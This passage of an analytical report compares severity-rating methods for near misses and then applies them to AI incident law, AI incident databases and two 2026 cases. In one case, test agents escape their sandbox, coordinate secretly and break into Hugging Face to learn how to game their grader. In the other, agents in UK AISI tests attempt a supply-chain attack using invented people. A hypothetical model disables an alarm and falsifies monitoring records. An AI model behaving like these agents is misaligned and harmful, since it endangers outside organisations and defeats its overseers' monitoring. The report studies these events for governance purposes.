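These samples were small, but the main result held up in a much larger one. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart surgery case online with 692 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person saw only one outcome, as an accident investigator would. People who read about a success rated the decision 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who read about a failure, depending on whether the patient or the physician made the decision. If ratings follow a bell curve, a difference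 of 0.77 means the average person who read about a success gave a higher rating than 78% of those who read about a failure. Among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64, with a wide margin of error (0.21 to 1.08). FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication.

These experiments tested how people judge decisions, not how they judge severity. Hindsight bias is more relevant to rating how close an event came to a worse outcome. In experiments Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a story had ended thought that ending had been more probable than people who didn't know did. An analyst who knows that two aircraft missed each other may likewise underestimate how likely they were to collide.

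### Near misses that look like successes

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the manager who escaped failure by luck much like the one who succeeded, and rated both significantly differently from the one whose mission failed.

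Near misses also affected people's later decisions. In further experiments, everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read about near misses. That group was more willing to choose a riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley conclude that near misses made people feel safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

Some reassurance can be rational. Suppose an engineer thinks a fault is equally likely to have a 10% or a 50% chance of destroying a spacecraft on each flight. The average chance is 30%. After one safe flight with the fault, the 10% figure is more plausible than the 50% figure, and the average falls to about 24%. But if the engineer already knew the chance was 30%, a safe flight would be no reason to revise it.

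Dillon and Tinsley later studied how people interpret a lucky escape. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) restricts "near miss" to good outcomes that depended on chance, which excludes last-minute heroic rescues. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a house saved from a mudslide by a random pattern of trees. The owner may see this as a *resilient* near miss and conclude that the house is safe from mudslides, or as a *vulnerable* near miss and conclude that the house was almost destroyed. Dillon reports that people who see an event as a resilient near miss are less likely to take precautions against the next hazard, and that information about how the event almost caused harm counteracts this.

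Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes studies in which even professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. But people don't always become complacent. Dillon cites research by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on South Carolina, where people evacuated for Hurricane Bertha in 1996, but it struck North Carolina instead. The unnecessary evacuation played only a minor role in what they did when Hurricane Fran approached later that year.

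Complacency at NASA contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam debris damaged the shuttle during launch, and it broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, foam had struck the shuttle on at least seven earlier launches without disaster.

This bias is a reason to have a written rule for potential severity. An analyst who must name the worst credible outcome and list the remaining barriers can't stop at "nobody was hurt". The experiments didn't test severity scales, so we can only infer that such a rule would reduce the bias, but Dillon found that information about what almost happened counteracts complacency.

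The rule should work even better if raters don't know the outcome. In *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three senior specialists in newborn care rated errors in orders for intravenous feeding without knowing what had happened to the patients. They assumed that each error had reached the patient and predicted the harm using NCC MERP categories C to I, so they used an index of actual harm to rate potential harm. It is easy to hide the outcome of a prescribing error from raters, but much harder to hide the outcome of a near collision that has been in the news.

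### Agreement about an accident that didn't happen

A written rule can make analysts consider potential severity, but they may still disagree about it, because no record can show whether a patient who lived would have died if a nurse had come a minute later.

Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers agree on 60% of cases. If most cases belong in one category, chance might produce 55% agreement, so kappa would be (0.60 − 0.55) ÷ (1 − 0.55) = 0.11.

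In *Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery*, four reviewers rated the severity of events that had occurred. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, three pharmacists rated the potential severity of prescribing errors in children's care. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers judged whether harmful drug reactions had been avoidable. This also requires judging what would have happened otherwise, though it is not a severity rating. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, and had about half of them rate each software flaw.

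| What the raters judged | Raters | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual severity in spine surgery | 4 | 141 events | Intraclass correlation 0.74 |
| Potential severity of prescribing errors | 3 | Shared sets of patient records | Kappa at least 0.76; 1.0 a year later |
| Whether a drug reaction was avoidable | 6 | 50 reports | Kappa 0.31 |
| CVSS attack vector, Google Chrome flaw | 99 | 1 flaw | Finn's coefficient 0.33 |
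| CVSS attack vector, Adobe Acrobat flaw | 99 | 1 flaw | Finn's coefficient 0.21 |

An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than between the raters. Finn's coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 if answers vary as much as random ones. The figures are therefore not directly comparable, but they give little support to the idea that people can agree only about actual harm. The pharmacists agreed well about harm that might have happened, and the spine reviewers reached only moderate agreement when they used another severity scale.

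The pharmacists had detailed written guidelines, and before the test they had practised on the same records and discussed their differences. Their high kappa shows that people can learn to apply one set of conventions consistently. It doesn't show that the conventions are right, because three pharmacists who all underestimated a drug's danger equally would also agree.

Agreement can also depend heavily on who the raters are. In the drug reaction study, one pair of reviewers agreed on 90% of cases (kappa 0.75), while another pair agreed on 60% (kappa 0.12).

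### What CVSS users disagreed about

The Chrome and Acrobat flaws both involve malicious code that arrives over the internet and then runs on the victim's computer. About 70% of users rated the Chrome flaw's attack vector as "network" and 30% as "local". For the Acrobat flaw, which an attacker exploits through a malformed document, about 60% chose "local" and 40% "network". The official examples give "network" for Chrome and "local" for Acrobat.

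One participant argued that the Acrobat document "comes from the network". Another replied in effect that a document sent by email doesn't attack the network software itself. They agreed on how the attack works but not on which part of it the metric describes. A flaw that gives an attacker full control but needs a user to do something scores 8.8 in version 3.1 if rated "network" and 7.8 if rated "local".

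Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed a severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed may be lower, because each person had rated four flaws. If one change was enough to count, a 1 in 4 chance of changing each rating would produce a figure of about 68%.

Wunder and colleagues chose metrics that experts had called troublesome, so their results probably exaggerate disagreement about CVSS as a whole. But they left out the impact metrics, the part of the score closest to potential severity, because those depend more on context. Participants commented on missing context 67 times for the impact metrics and eight times for attack vector. Agreement about impact could therefore be worse when raters know little about the affected system.

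Evidence is mixed on whether experience helps raters. Wunder and colleagues found that correct answers depended more on the metrics than on a rater's experience or knowledge of the CVSS documents. They also describe a 2020 experiment by Allodi and colleagues with 73 participants. In that experiment, accuracy improved with work experience, but even security experts gave a broad range of scores.

None of these studies measured agreement on the NCC MERP index, INES, the EF scale or the European aviation scheme, and good agreement on one scale is weak evidence about another. The implausible green scores in EASA's data suggest a problem with aviation scoring, but they don't show how often two analysts would disagree about the same event. Giving the same 50 reports to analysts in several countries and comparing their scores would test this directly.

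### Ways to reduce disagreement

With a fixed list of scenarios, such as EASA's ten types of accident, raters choose from the same possibilities. This is a fairly good answer to the complaint that an imaginative analyst can turn any event into a catastrophe. But a list can leave out something new, as the risk models left out the corroded lid at Davis-Besse.

Barrier checklists address the complaint that closeness is a guess. They replace one large judgement with several smaller ones, but this doesn't guarantee better agreement. Two analysts with a 90% chance of agreeing on each of four independent steps will agree on all four only 66% of the time. But a checklist shows where they differ, such as over whether an unused cockpit warning would have worked.

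Stating an assumption can prevent that kind of disagreement. The newborn care specialists all assumed that the error had reached the patient, so none of them lowered a rating because a pharmacist might have caught it. The assumption may be too pessimistic for some hospitals, but readers can see it and adjust for it.

Using several raters reduces the effect of one person's mistake. If each rater has an 80% chance of choosing correctly between two levels, the majority of three will be right about 90% of the time. This is true only if their mistakes are independent, and three raters who all know that nobody was hurt may share the same bias. The newborn care study accepted a rating if at least two of the three specialists agreed, and left errors on which no two agreed out of its main analysis. A regulator can't leave out its hardest cases, but it can publish the range of ratings.

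Hospitals can also use a procedure that takes less work. In *A cost–benefit analysis of hospital-wide medication reviews*, the pharmacist who found a problem rated it first, and a second pharmacist reassessed the rating. They discussed any difference and consulted a third pharmacist only if they still disagreed.

Some disagreement comes from missing facts. The obvious solution is a provisional rating, like those INES allows, and the rater can say which finding would change the level. This helps less when the dispute is about what a person would have done.

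### Ratings and the willingness to report

Analysts can rate only the events they hear about. A fatal crash is hard to hide, but a near miss may be known only to the people involved. If reporting it could lead to a high public rating and blame, they have a reason to keep quiet. Underreporting is therefore more likely to distort ratings based on potential severity than ratings based on outcomes.

Suppose an airline's crews have 100 near misses a year and report 80. The authority then starts publishing a severity rating for each report, and newspapers print the worst ones. The next year, crews again have 100 near misses but report only 40.

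If harmless events get no rating, managers may ignore them. A study of airlines by Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that the industry learned from some near misses, but Newswise reports that the ones people consider benign "might be slipping through the cracks". BYU News reports that NASA recorded and used near misses better when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. This evidence is about attention and blame in general, so it doesn't show how much a public severity level by itself changes reporting.

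Confidential reporting is one way to address the fear of blame. Staff who run the system may know who made a report and can ask that person questions, but they don't pass on the name. The Railway Association of Canada's *Shared Lessons about Near Miss Reporting Across Industries* (2023) draws on confidential rail systems and recommends making reports easy to submit, reducing blame and telling workers what came of their reports. People who never hear back have little reason to report again. The US Department of Defense commissioned CNA's *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025) to examine how to improve the department's near-miss systems.

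An organisation can also score potential severity internally to choose what to investigate, and publish only the confirmed harm. A near-miss report can then lead to an investigation without making the news. But outsiders can't challenge a score they never see, and a company that rates its own near misses has a reason to choose mild scenarios. A regulator could check this by rescoring a random sample of reports. It could also publish totals for each type of accident, as EASA does, so that the public can see where the danger is without learning who reported it.

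## How AI incident rules and databases treat events with little harm

An AI company can usually keep a near miss private, because few laws require reports of AI incidents and most of those apply only after harm has occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union, California and New York had AI-specific reporting requirements, with New York's taking effect in 2027.

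### Incidents and hazards in the OECD's definitions

The OECD separates AI events by whether they did harm. An "AI incident" is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

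Experts and policymakers spent more than 18 months on these definitions, according to *Name it to tame it*, an article on the OECD's AI site. They also proposed definitions of a "serious AI incident", a "serious AI hazard" and an "AI disaster". A hazard has done no harm, so its seriousness depends only on the harm it could do. How close the event came to causing harm matters only in deciding whether that harm is plausible. Events B and C from the opening section could both be serious AI hazards, although B had a 1 in 10 chance of killing 150 people and C had a 1 in 10,000 chance.

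The OECD's definitions don't oblige anyone to report anything. Each government decides which incidents and hazards its own rules will cover.

### The EU's requirement that harm resulted

The EU's AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
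- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The third item can include events with no physical or financial damage, such as a hiring system that ranks women lower. Otherwise, a near miss doesn't qualify as a serious incident. The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it defines a serious incident only by the harm that resulted. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, left both definitions unchanged, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

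The European Commission's original 2021 proposal seems to have been broader, also covering events that "might have led" to serious harm. Suppose a medical AI system misses a tumour and a doctor notices it in time. The system's supplier would presumably have had to report this under the 2021 wording, but under the final wording it has to report only if the patient is seriously harmed. Concern about the number of reports may explain the change, but that is a guess.

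Article 73 of the Act gives providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems, two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other cases. A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did (*Article 73*). Providers may therefore have to report harm before they are certain of its cause, but they don't have to report events that could have caused harm and didn't.

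This fits poorly with one of the law's aims. Article 73 is meant to "detect risks early", according to the European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents*. The draft guidance, from September 2025, counts misclassifications, sharp drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, as Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* reports. Reporting a death may still help to prevent later ones, but a provider doesn't have to report these possible early signs of danger unless they lead to one of the listed results.

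In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early October.

It is also unclear when the reporting duty starts in practice. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus does not appear to have moved that date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Omnibus postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in another chapter. But those sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that, for stand-alone systems, they apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk systems and so nothing to report.

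### Stolen models and laboratory tests

The Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it treats as posing "systemic risk", to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Commission's reporting template for these models, which accompanies a voluntary Code of Practice, has the same deadlines of two, ten and 15 days and adds one of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, such breaches include the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

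A provider has half as long to report the theft of a model as it has to report a death, even if the theft has not yet hurt anyone. The deadline reflects urgency more than severity, because officials may still be able to stop the thief from using the model. Even so, the template treats this one kind of event much as a scale based on potential severity would.

The Code also asks providers to monitor their models after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that it specifies no method for analysing the monitoring data.

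The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system or model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. This could matter for events like those of summer 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. If a model is not yet on the market, the Act's coverage of such an event may depend on whether a test meant to stay in the laboratory counts as "real-world" once the agent has got out.

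### California's exception for deception

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote its four kinds of "critical safety incident", which are in substance:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
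2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The first three require harm, but the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer, does not. Monitoring is one of the barriers between a dangerous model and an accident, and a model that deceives its developer has got past that barrier even if it does nothing else. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it, but it might count if it happens in a test with another purpose.

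The phrase "materially increased" resembles the NRC's increase in core damage probability, but the NRC has a model of each plant and a threshold of about one in a million. California's definition has no numerical threshold, so two developers could see the same deception and reasonably disagree about whether they have to report it.

A developer has 15 days to report to the California Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

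By these definitions, if a model is stolen but nobody has been hurt, the theft is reportable under the EU template but not under the first category of California's SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, adopts California's definition. An earlier version tied safety incidents to much larger harms, namely the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in damage.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) takes a different approach that doesn't depend on harm. A company would have to write a "national security case" for a frontier system before releasing it, then report any event that weakens a claim in that case. If the company had claimed that its monitoring would catch a model that copied itself, a copy that went unnoticed for a day would be an incident, whatever the copy did. The weakness is that a company that claims little has little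 to report, so somebody would have to check that the case was complete.

### One harmless event under each definition

Suppose a frontier model that is already on the market controls the chlorine supply at a city's waterworks. A gas alarm keeps interrupting its work, so the model disables the alarm and sends false records to its developer's monitoring system. An engineer notices an hour later. No gas has leaked, and the water supply has not been interrupted.

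The table assumes that all the rules are in force and that the waterworks system is high-risk. The last column differs only in assuming that gas leaks during that hour and seriously injures a worker.

| Definition | Nobody harmed | One worker seriously injured |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | AI hazard, with no duty to report | AI incident, with no duty to report |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Not reportable | Reportable within 15 days |
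| EU template, general-purpose models | Possibly reportable, if it counts as a serious cybersecurity breach | Reportable within 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Possibly reportable, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable if it counts as loss of control, and possibly for the deception |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California |
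| National security case (proposal) | Reportable if it weakens a claim in the case | Reportable if it weakens a claim in the case |

Under the EU's rule for high-risk systems, the duty to report depends on whether gas happened to leak in that hour. California's rule depends less on luck and more on a judgement of how much the risk increased. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has an incentive to conclude that the risk hardly increased.

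### How the databases grade events

Public databases can include incidents that no law requires anyone to report, because they collect them mainly from news reports and submissions. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. It has also proposed a lower tier, "issues", for "a risk of a harm event" (*Incidents Issues Variants*).

The waterworks event would probably be an incident in this database, because it nearly caused harm, but the OECD would call it a hazard. The numbers of "incidents" in the two collections are therefore not directly comparable. A third collection, the AIAAIC Repository, includes events that potentially cause harm, but only once they become public.

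These definitions determine which events enter a database but don't rate their severity. To assess severity, several projects build on the AI Harm Framework from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Sidhu and colleagues describe the framework as separating harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. It also separates tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm.

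The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* adds severity levels to CSET's categories. Its scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), with measurable criteria, and covers ten types of harm, including physical harm, financial loss and loss of privacy. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) calls the tool a proof of concept and explains that a language model assigns the levels after reading the incident reports.

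Each type of harm has three ratings. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, define them as follows:

- *Direct* severity covers harm that the records associate directly with the incident.
- *Indirect* severity covers secondary harm.
- *Inferred* severity covers further harm that the rater infers from the information about the incident.

Ten types with three ratings each make 30 ratings per incident. The June 2026 data cover 1,498 incidents, for a total of 44,940 ratings.

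The definition of the inferred rating doesn't make clear whether it covers potential harm or only actual harm. Suppose a chatbot publishes customers' home addresses. A rater might infer that some customers probably received threats that no newspaper reported, which would be actual harm, or that a stalker could have found someone, which would be potential harm. Giudici and colleagues analyse all three ratings as evidence of realised harm, which favours counting only actual harm. If that is right, the waterworks event should have a low rating in all three columns, however many people the gas could have killed.

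The levels can also be very wide. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale adapted from the work of CSET and Mylius. Its Level 4 includes:

- mass casualties, up to a million deaths
- property damage of $100 million to $10 billion
- privacy breaches that affect more than a million people.

The top of the range for property damage is 100 times the bottom. Mylius doesn't claim that a level means the same amount of harm in every category, so the levels shouldn't be averaged across categories, because averaging them would count a million leaked addresses as equal to mass casualties.

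### Whether near misses should count as incidents

Sidhu and colleagues describe a debate about how much companies should have to report. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, writing for CSET, want mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents of any severity. The main argument, which aviation and nuclear power already accept, is that harmless events can show where the next accident will come from. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries look for near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. Reports of minor events can also reveal harms that look trivial one at a time but are severe in total.

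The main argument against reporting near misses is the workload. Suppose a chatbot has ten million conversations a day, and in one of every million it gives dangerous advice that the user ignores. That single product would produce ten near misses a day, or 3,650 a year. If officials have to read every report, they could overlook the one about the waterworks.

It is also unclear whether those 3,650 conversations count as one near miss or many. A flaw in an AI model can affect every copy at once, whereas a near collision between aircraft involves only two or three of them. Sidhu and colleagues list this counting question as an open problem even for events that did harm.

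Near misses can also make trends harder to read. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. Of the 12, six were individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts, three were reports of safety tests, and three combined many cases in one account. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the number of individual cases tripled. Tests are useful evidence about a chatbot, but more tests can raise the count even if the chatbot hasn't become more dangerous.

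A reporting duty works only if somebody notices the event. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A near miss often gives nobody a reason to complain, so companies would probably miss a larger share of near misses than of harmful events.

These objections apply to a duty to report every near miss, but much less to a duty to report a few well-defined kinds. Model theft, for example, is easy to define and should be rare. Wei and Heim treat the level of harm that triggers a report and the enforcement of reporting as separate design choices. A law could therefore require reports of harm and of a short list of near misses, and leave other reports voluntary.

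### Proposed severity scales

As of early October 2026, nobody seems to have adopted or proposed a severity scale for AI incidents modelled on INES. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a rating for ways of getting around a model's safeguards, but like CVSS it rates flaws, not incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes criteria for escalation, some of which apply before anyone has confirmed harm.

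The closest thing to an INES for AI may be a set of warning levels for loss of control, where people can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what an AI system does. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) proposed these levels in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The levels depend on seven warning signs, including deception, manipulation, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation.

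| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning signs |
| 1 | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same sign |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm on a large scale |

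Harmless events can reach Level 3 on this scale, as they can on INES. Measurable harm first appears at Level 4, whereas INES already rates a radiation burn at Level 3. INES also rates a harmless event by the safeguards that remained, while these levels depend mostly on where warning signs appeared and how often. A single deception in real use would be Level 2 whether the model controlled a waterworks or a music playlist. The level also rises as incidents accumulate, so it describes the general state of the danger better than it describes any one event.

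The list of conditions for Level 4 can also be read in two ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) rates three sets of incidents from summer 2026 at Level 2. In one of those cases, it finds three of the seven signs: deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Three signs in a single case is one of the conditions for Level 4. If any one condition is enough, that case was rated two levels too low. If a case has to meet all of them, a harmless event can never rise above Level 3, because measurable harm is one of the conditions.

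## Rating two AI incidents of 2026 by each method

In July 2026, AI agents under test attacked real organisations and people in two separate incidents. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps, without a person directing each step. Investigators have published enough about both incidents to try the rating methods on them. The ratings here are unofficial illustrations, and some rest on invented numbers.

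### The intrusion into Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, and it ran the agents in an environment without direct internet access. On 8 July agents found a way onto the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

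According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, and copied credentials, four private code repositories and some private data. They also drafted a change to Hugging Face's source code, but it never reached the live service.

OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged messages on an improvised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for ways to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

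The barrier to the internet, the separation between agents and OpenAI's response to earlier alerts all failed. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. On-call staff traced it to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. Staff closed the routes they knew of, and the tests resumed on 7 July, a day before agents got out again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. These events were precursors, but a scale based on harm would have rated the 5 July discovery close to zero because the only visible damage was an outage of an internal service.

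It is less clear what stopped the attack. Wijk and colleagues say activity dropped on 12 July because many agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified, and because the attack was not producing useful clues. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, a week after the attack.

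At least two outcomes could count as the worst credible one. One is a long outage, which agents had already caused at OpenAI on 4 July by overloading the internal service. A worse one is altered code reaching Hugging Face's live systems and spreading to companies that download from it. The agents had the credentials and had drafted a change, but there is little sign that they were trying to do damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The independent investigation's scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, although how close the incident came to a worse outcome depends heavily on the answer.

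### The British test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models before and after release. From 25 to 28 July, it tested seven models' hacking skills on simulated networks. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

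In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) later reported that a student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, had helped stop it by warning the maintainer that the code contained malware.

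UK AISI had left the internet open, so the agents didn't break out of a sealed environment. The models' training failed to keep them from attacking outsiders, and the monitoring, which was not designed to watch the tests as they ran, also failed. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm but calls the margin "narrow" in several cases.

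The worst credible outcome is that the maintainer accepts the code and it runs on the computers of the project's users. The harm would depend mostly on how many people install it before someone notices. As a rough guide, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another incident, in which an agent published a malicious package during one of Anthropic's tests. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

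### Four ratings of each event

| Method | Hugging Face intrusion | AISI tests | What the rater has to assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm alone, Levels 1–5 | 2 or 3 | 1 | How to grade stolen data |
| Weakened safeguards, with a ceiling at Level 3 | 2 or 3 | 3 | Maximum consequences, layers left |
| Barriers left, as expected loss | £10 million | £100,000 | Possible loss, number and strength of barriers |
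| Two separate numbers | Actual 2 or 3, potential 4 | Actual 1, potential 3 at most | Possible loss |

Rating by harm alone uses the five-level scale from the AI incident databases and needs the fewest assumptions. A case comparable to the Hugging Face intrusion is an exposed database from which researchers obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rates the actual harm in that case at severity 2 to 3. The AISI tests get the lowest level because nobody has found any damage.

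Even that is open to dispute. The OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, classes the attack on the project as an incident rather than a hazard, on the grounds that deceiving a developer is itself a harm. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the OECD says the monitor's content does not represent its official views.

*Weakened safeguards with a ceiling.* This INES method counts safety layers. The checks on new code before it goes live and the security team that discovered the intrusion were arguably two remaining layers between the agents and Hugging Face's users. But agents with administrator-level access might have got around the code checks, which would leave one layer. In the AISI case, the student's warning and the maintainer's refusal count as only one layer, because the maintainer may have relied on the warning.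 AISI's own alert came after the agent had submitted the code, so it might have been too late to protect users.

| Layers left | Worst possible accident: Levels 5–7 | Worst possible accident: Levels 3–4 | Worst possible accident: Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, two layers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hugging Face, one layer | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| AISI, one layer | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ratings in the summary table assume the first of these columns. INES bases the maximum on the type of work a facility does, and both organisations were testing very capable models with safeguards off, so both events should have the same maximum. A nuclear engineer can calculate how much radioactive material a research reactor contains, but AI researchers disagree about whether the worst an escaped model could cause is an expensive outage or a global catastrophe. Switching between these two assumptions changes each rating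 by two levels, which is nearly the whole range available to a harmless event.

If two layers remained at Hugging Face, the AISI case ranks above the Hugging Face case even though the AISI case did no harm. INES allows an extra level for signs of poor safety culture, so a rater could remove the difference by adding a level to the Hugging Face rating for OpenAI's handling of the earlier alerts.

*Barriers left before the worst credible outcome.* The European aviation scheme grades severity by possible deaths, but neither event seems likely to have killed anyone, so these ratings use financial losses instead. They keep the scheme's assumption that each remaining barrier makes the worse outcome ten times less likely. All the loss figures are invented, including the £1,000 per infected computer used for the AISI case.

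| Worst credible outcome | Assumed loss | Expected loss with one barrier left | Expected loss with two barriers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: long outage | £10 million | £1 million | £100,000 |
| Hugging Face: altered code spreads | £1 billion | £100 million | £10 million |
| AISI: code runs on 15 computers | £15,000 | £1,500 | £150 |
| AISI: code runs on 1,000 computers | £1 million | £100,000 | £10,000 |
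| AISI: code runs on 100,000 computers | £100 million | £10 million | £1 million |

The summary table uses the altered code with two barriers left for Hugging Face, and 1,000 computers with one barrier left for AISI. Other reasonable choices change the Hugging Face figure by a factor of up to 1,000 and the AISI figure by a factor of more than 60,000. The ranges overlap, so the order of the two incidents can reverse. The failure rate assumed for each barrier matters less. Raising it from one in ten to one in three increases the expected loss about elevenfold when two barriers are left.

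*Two separate numbers.* This method leaves out closeness, so the rater doesn't have to guess how strong the barriers were, but still has to estimate the possible loss. A loss of £1 billion falls in Level 4, which covers property damage of $100 million to $10 billion in the expert survey's version of the scale. A loss of £1 million falls below Level 4, but the AISI case would also reach that level if the code could have spread to 100,000 computers.

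### What 10 runs in 122 adds

Each of these ratings covers a single event and leaves out how often such events occur. AISI's figures help show the frequency because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%, so AISI should have expected more such actions if it had repeated the exercise unchanged.

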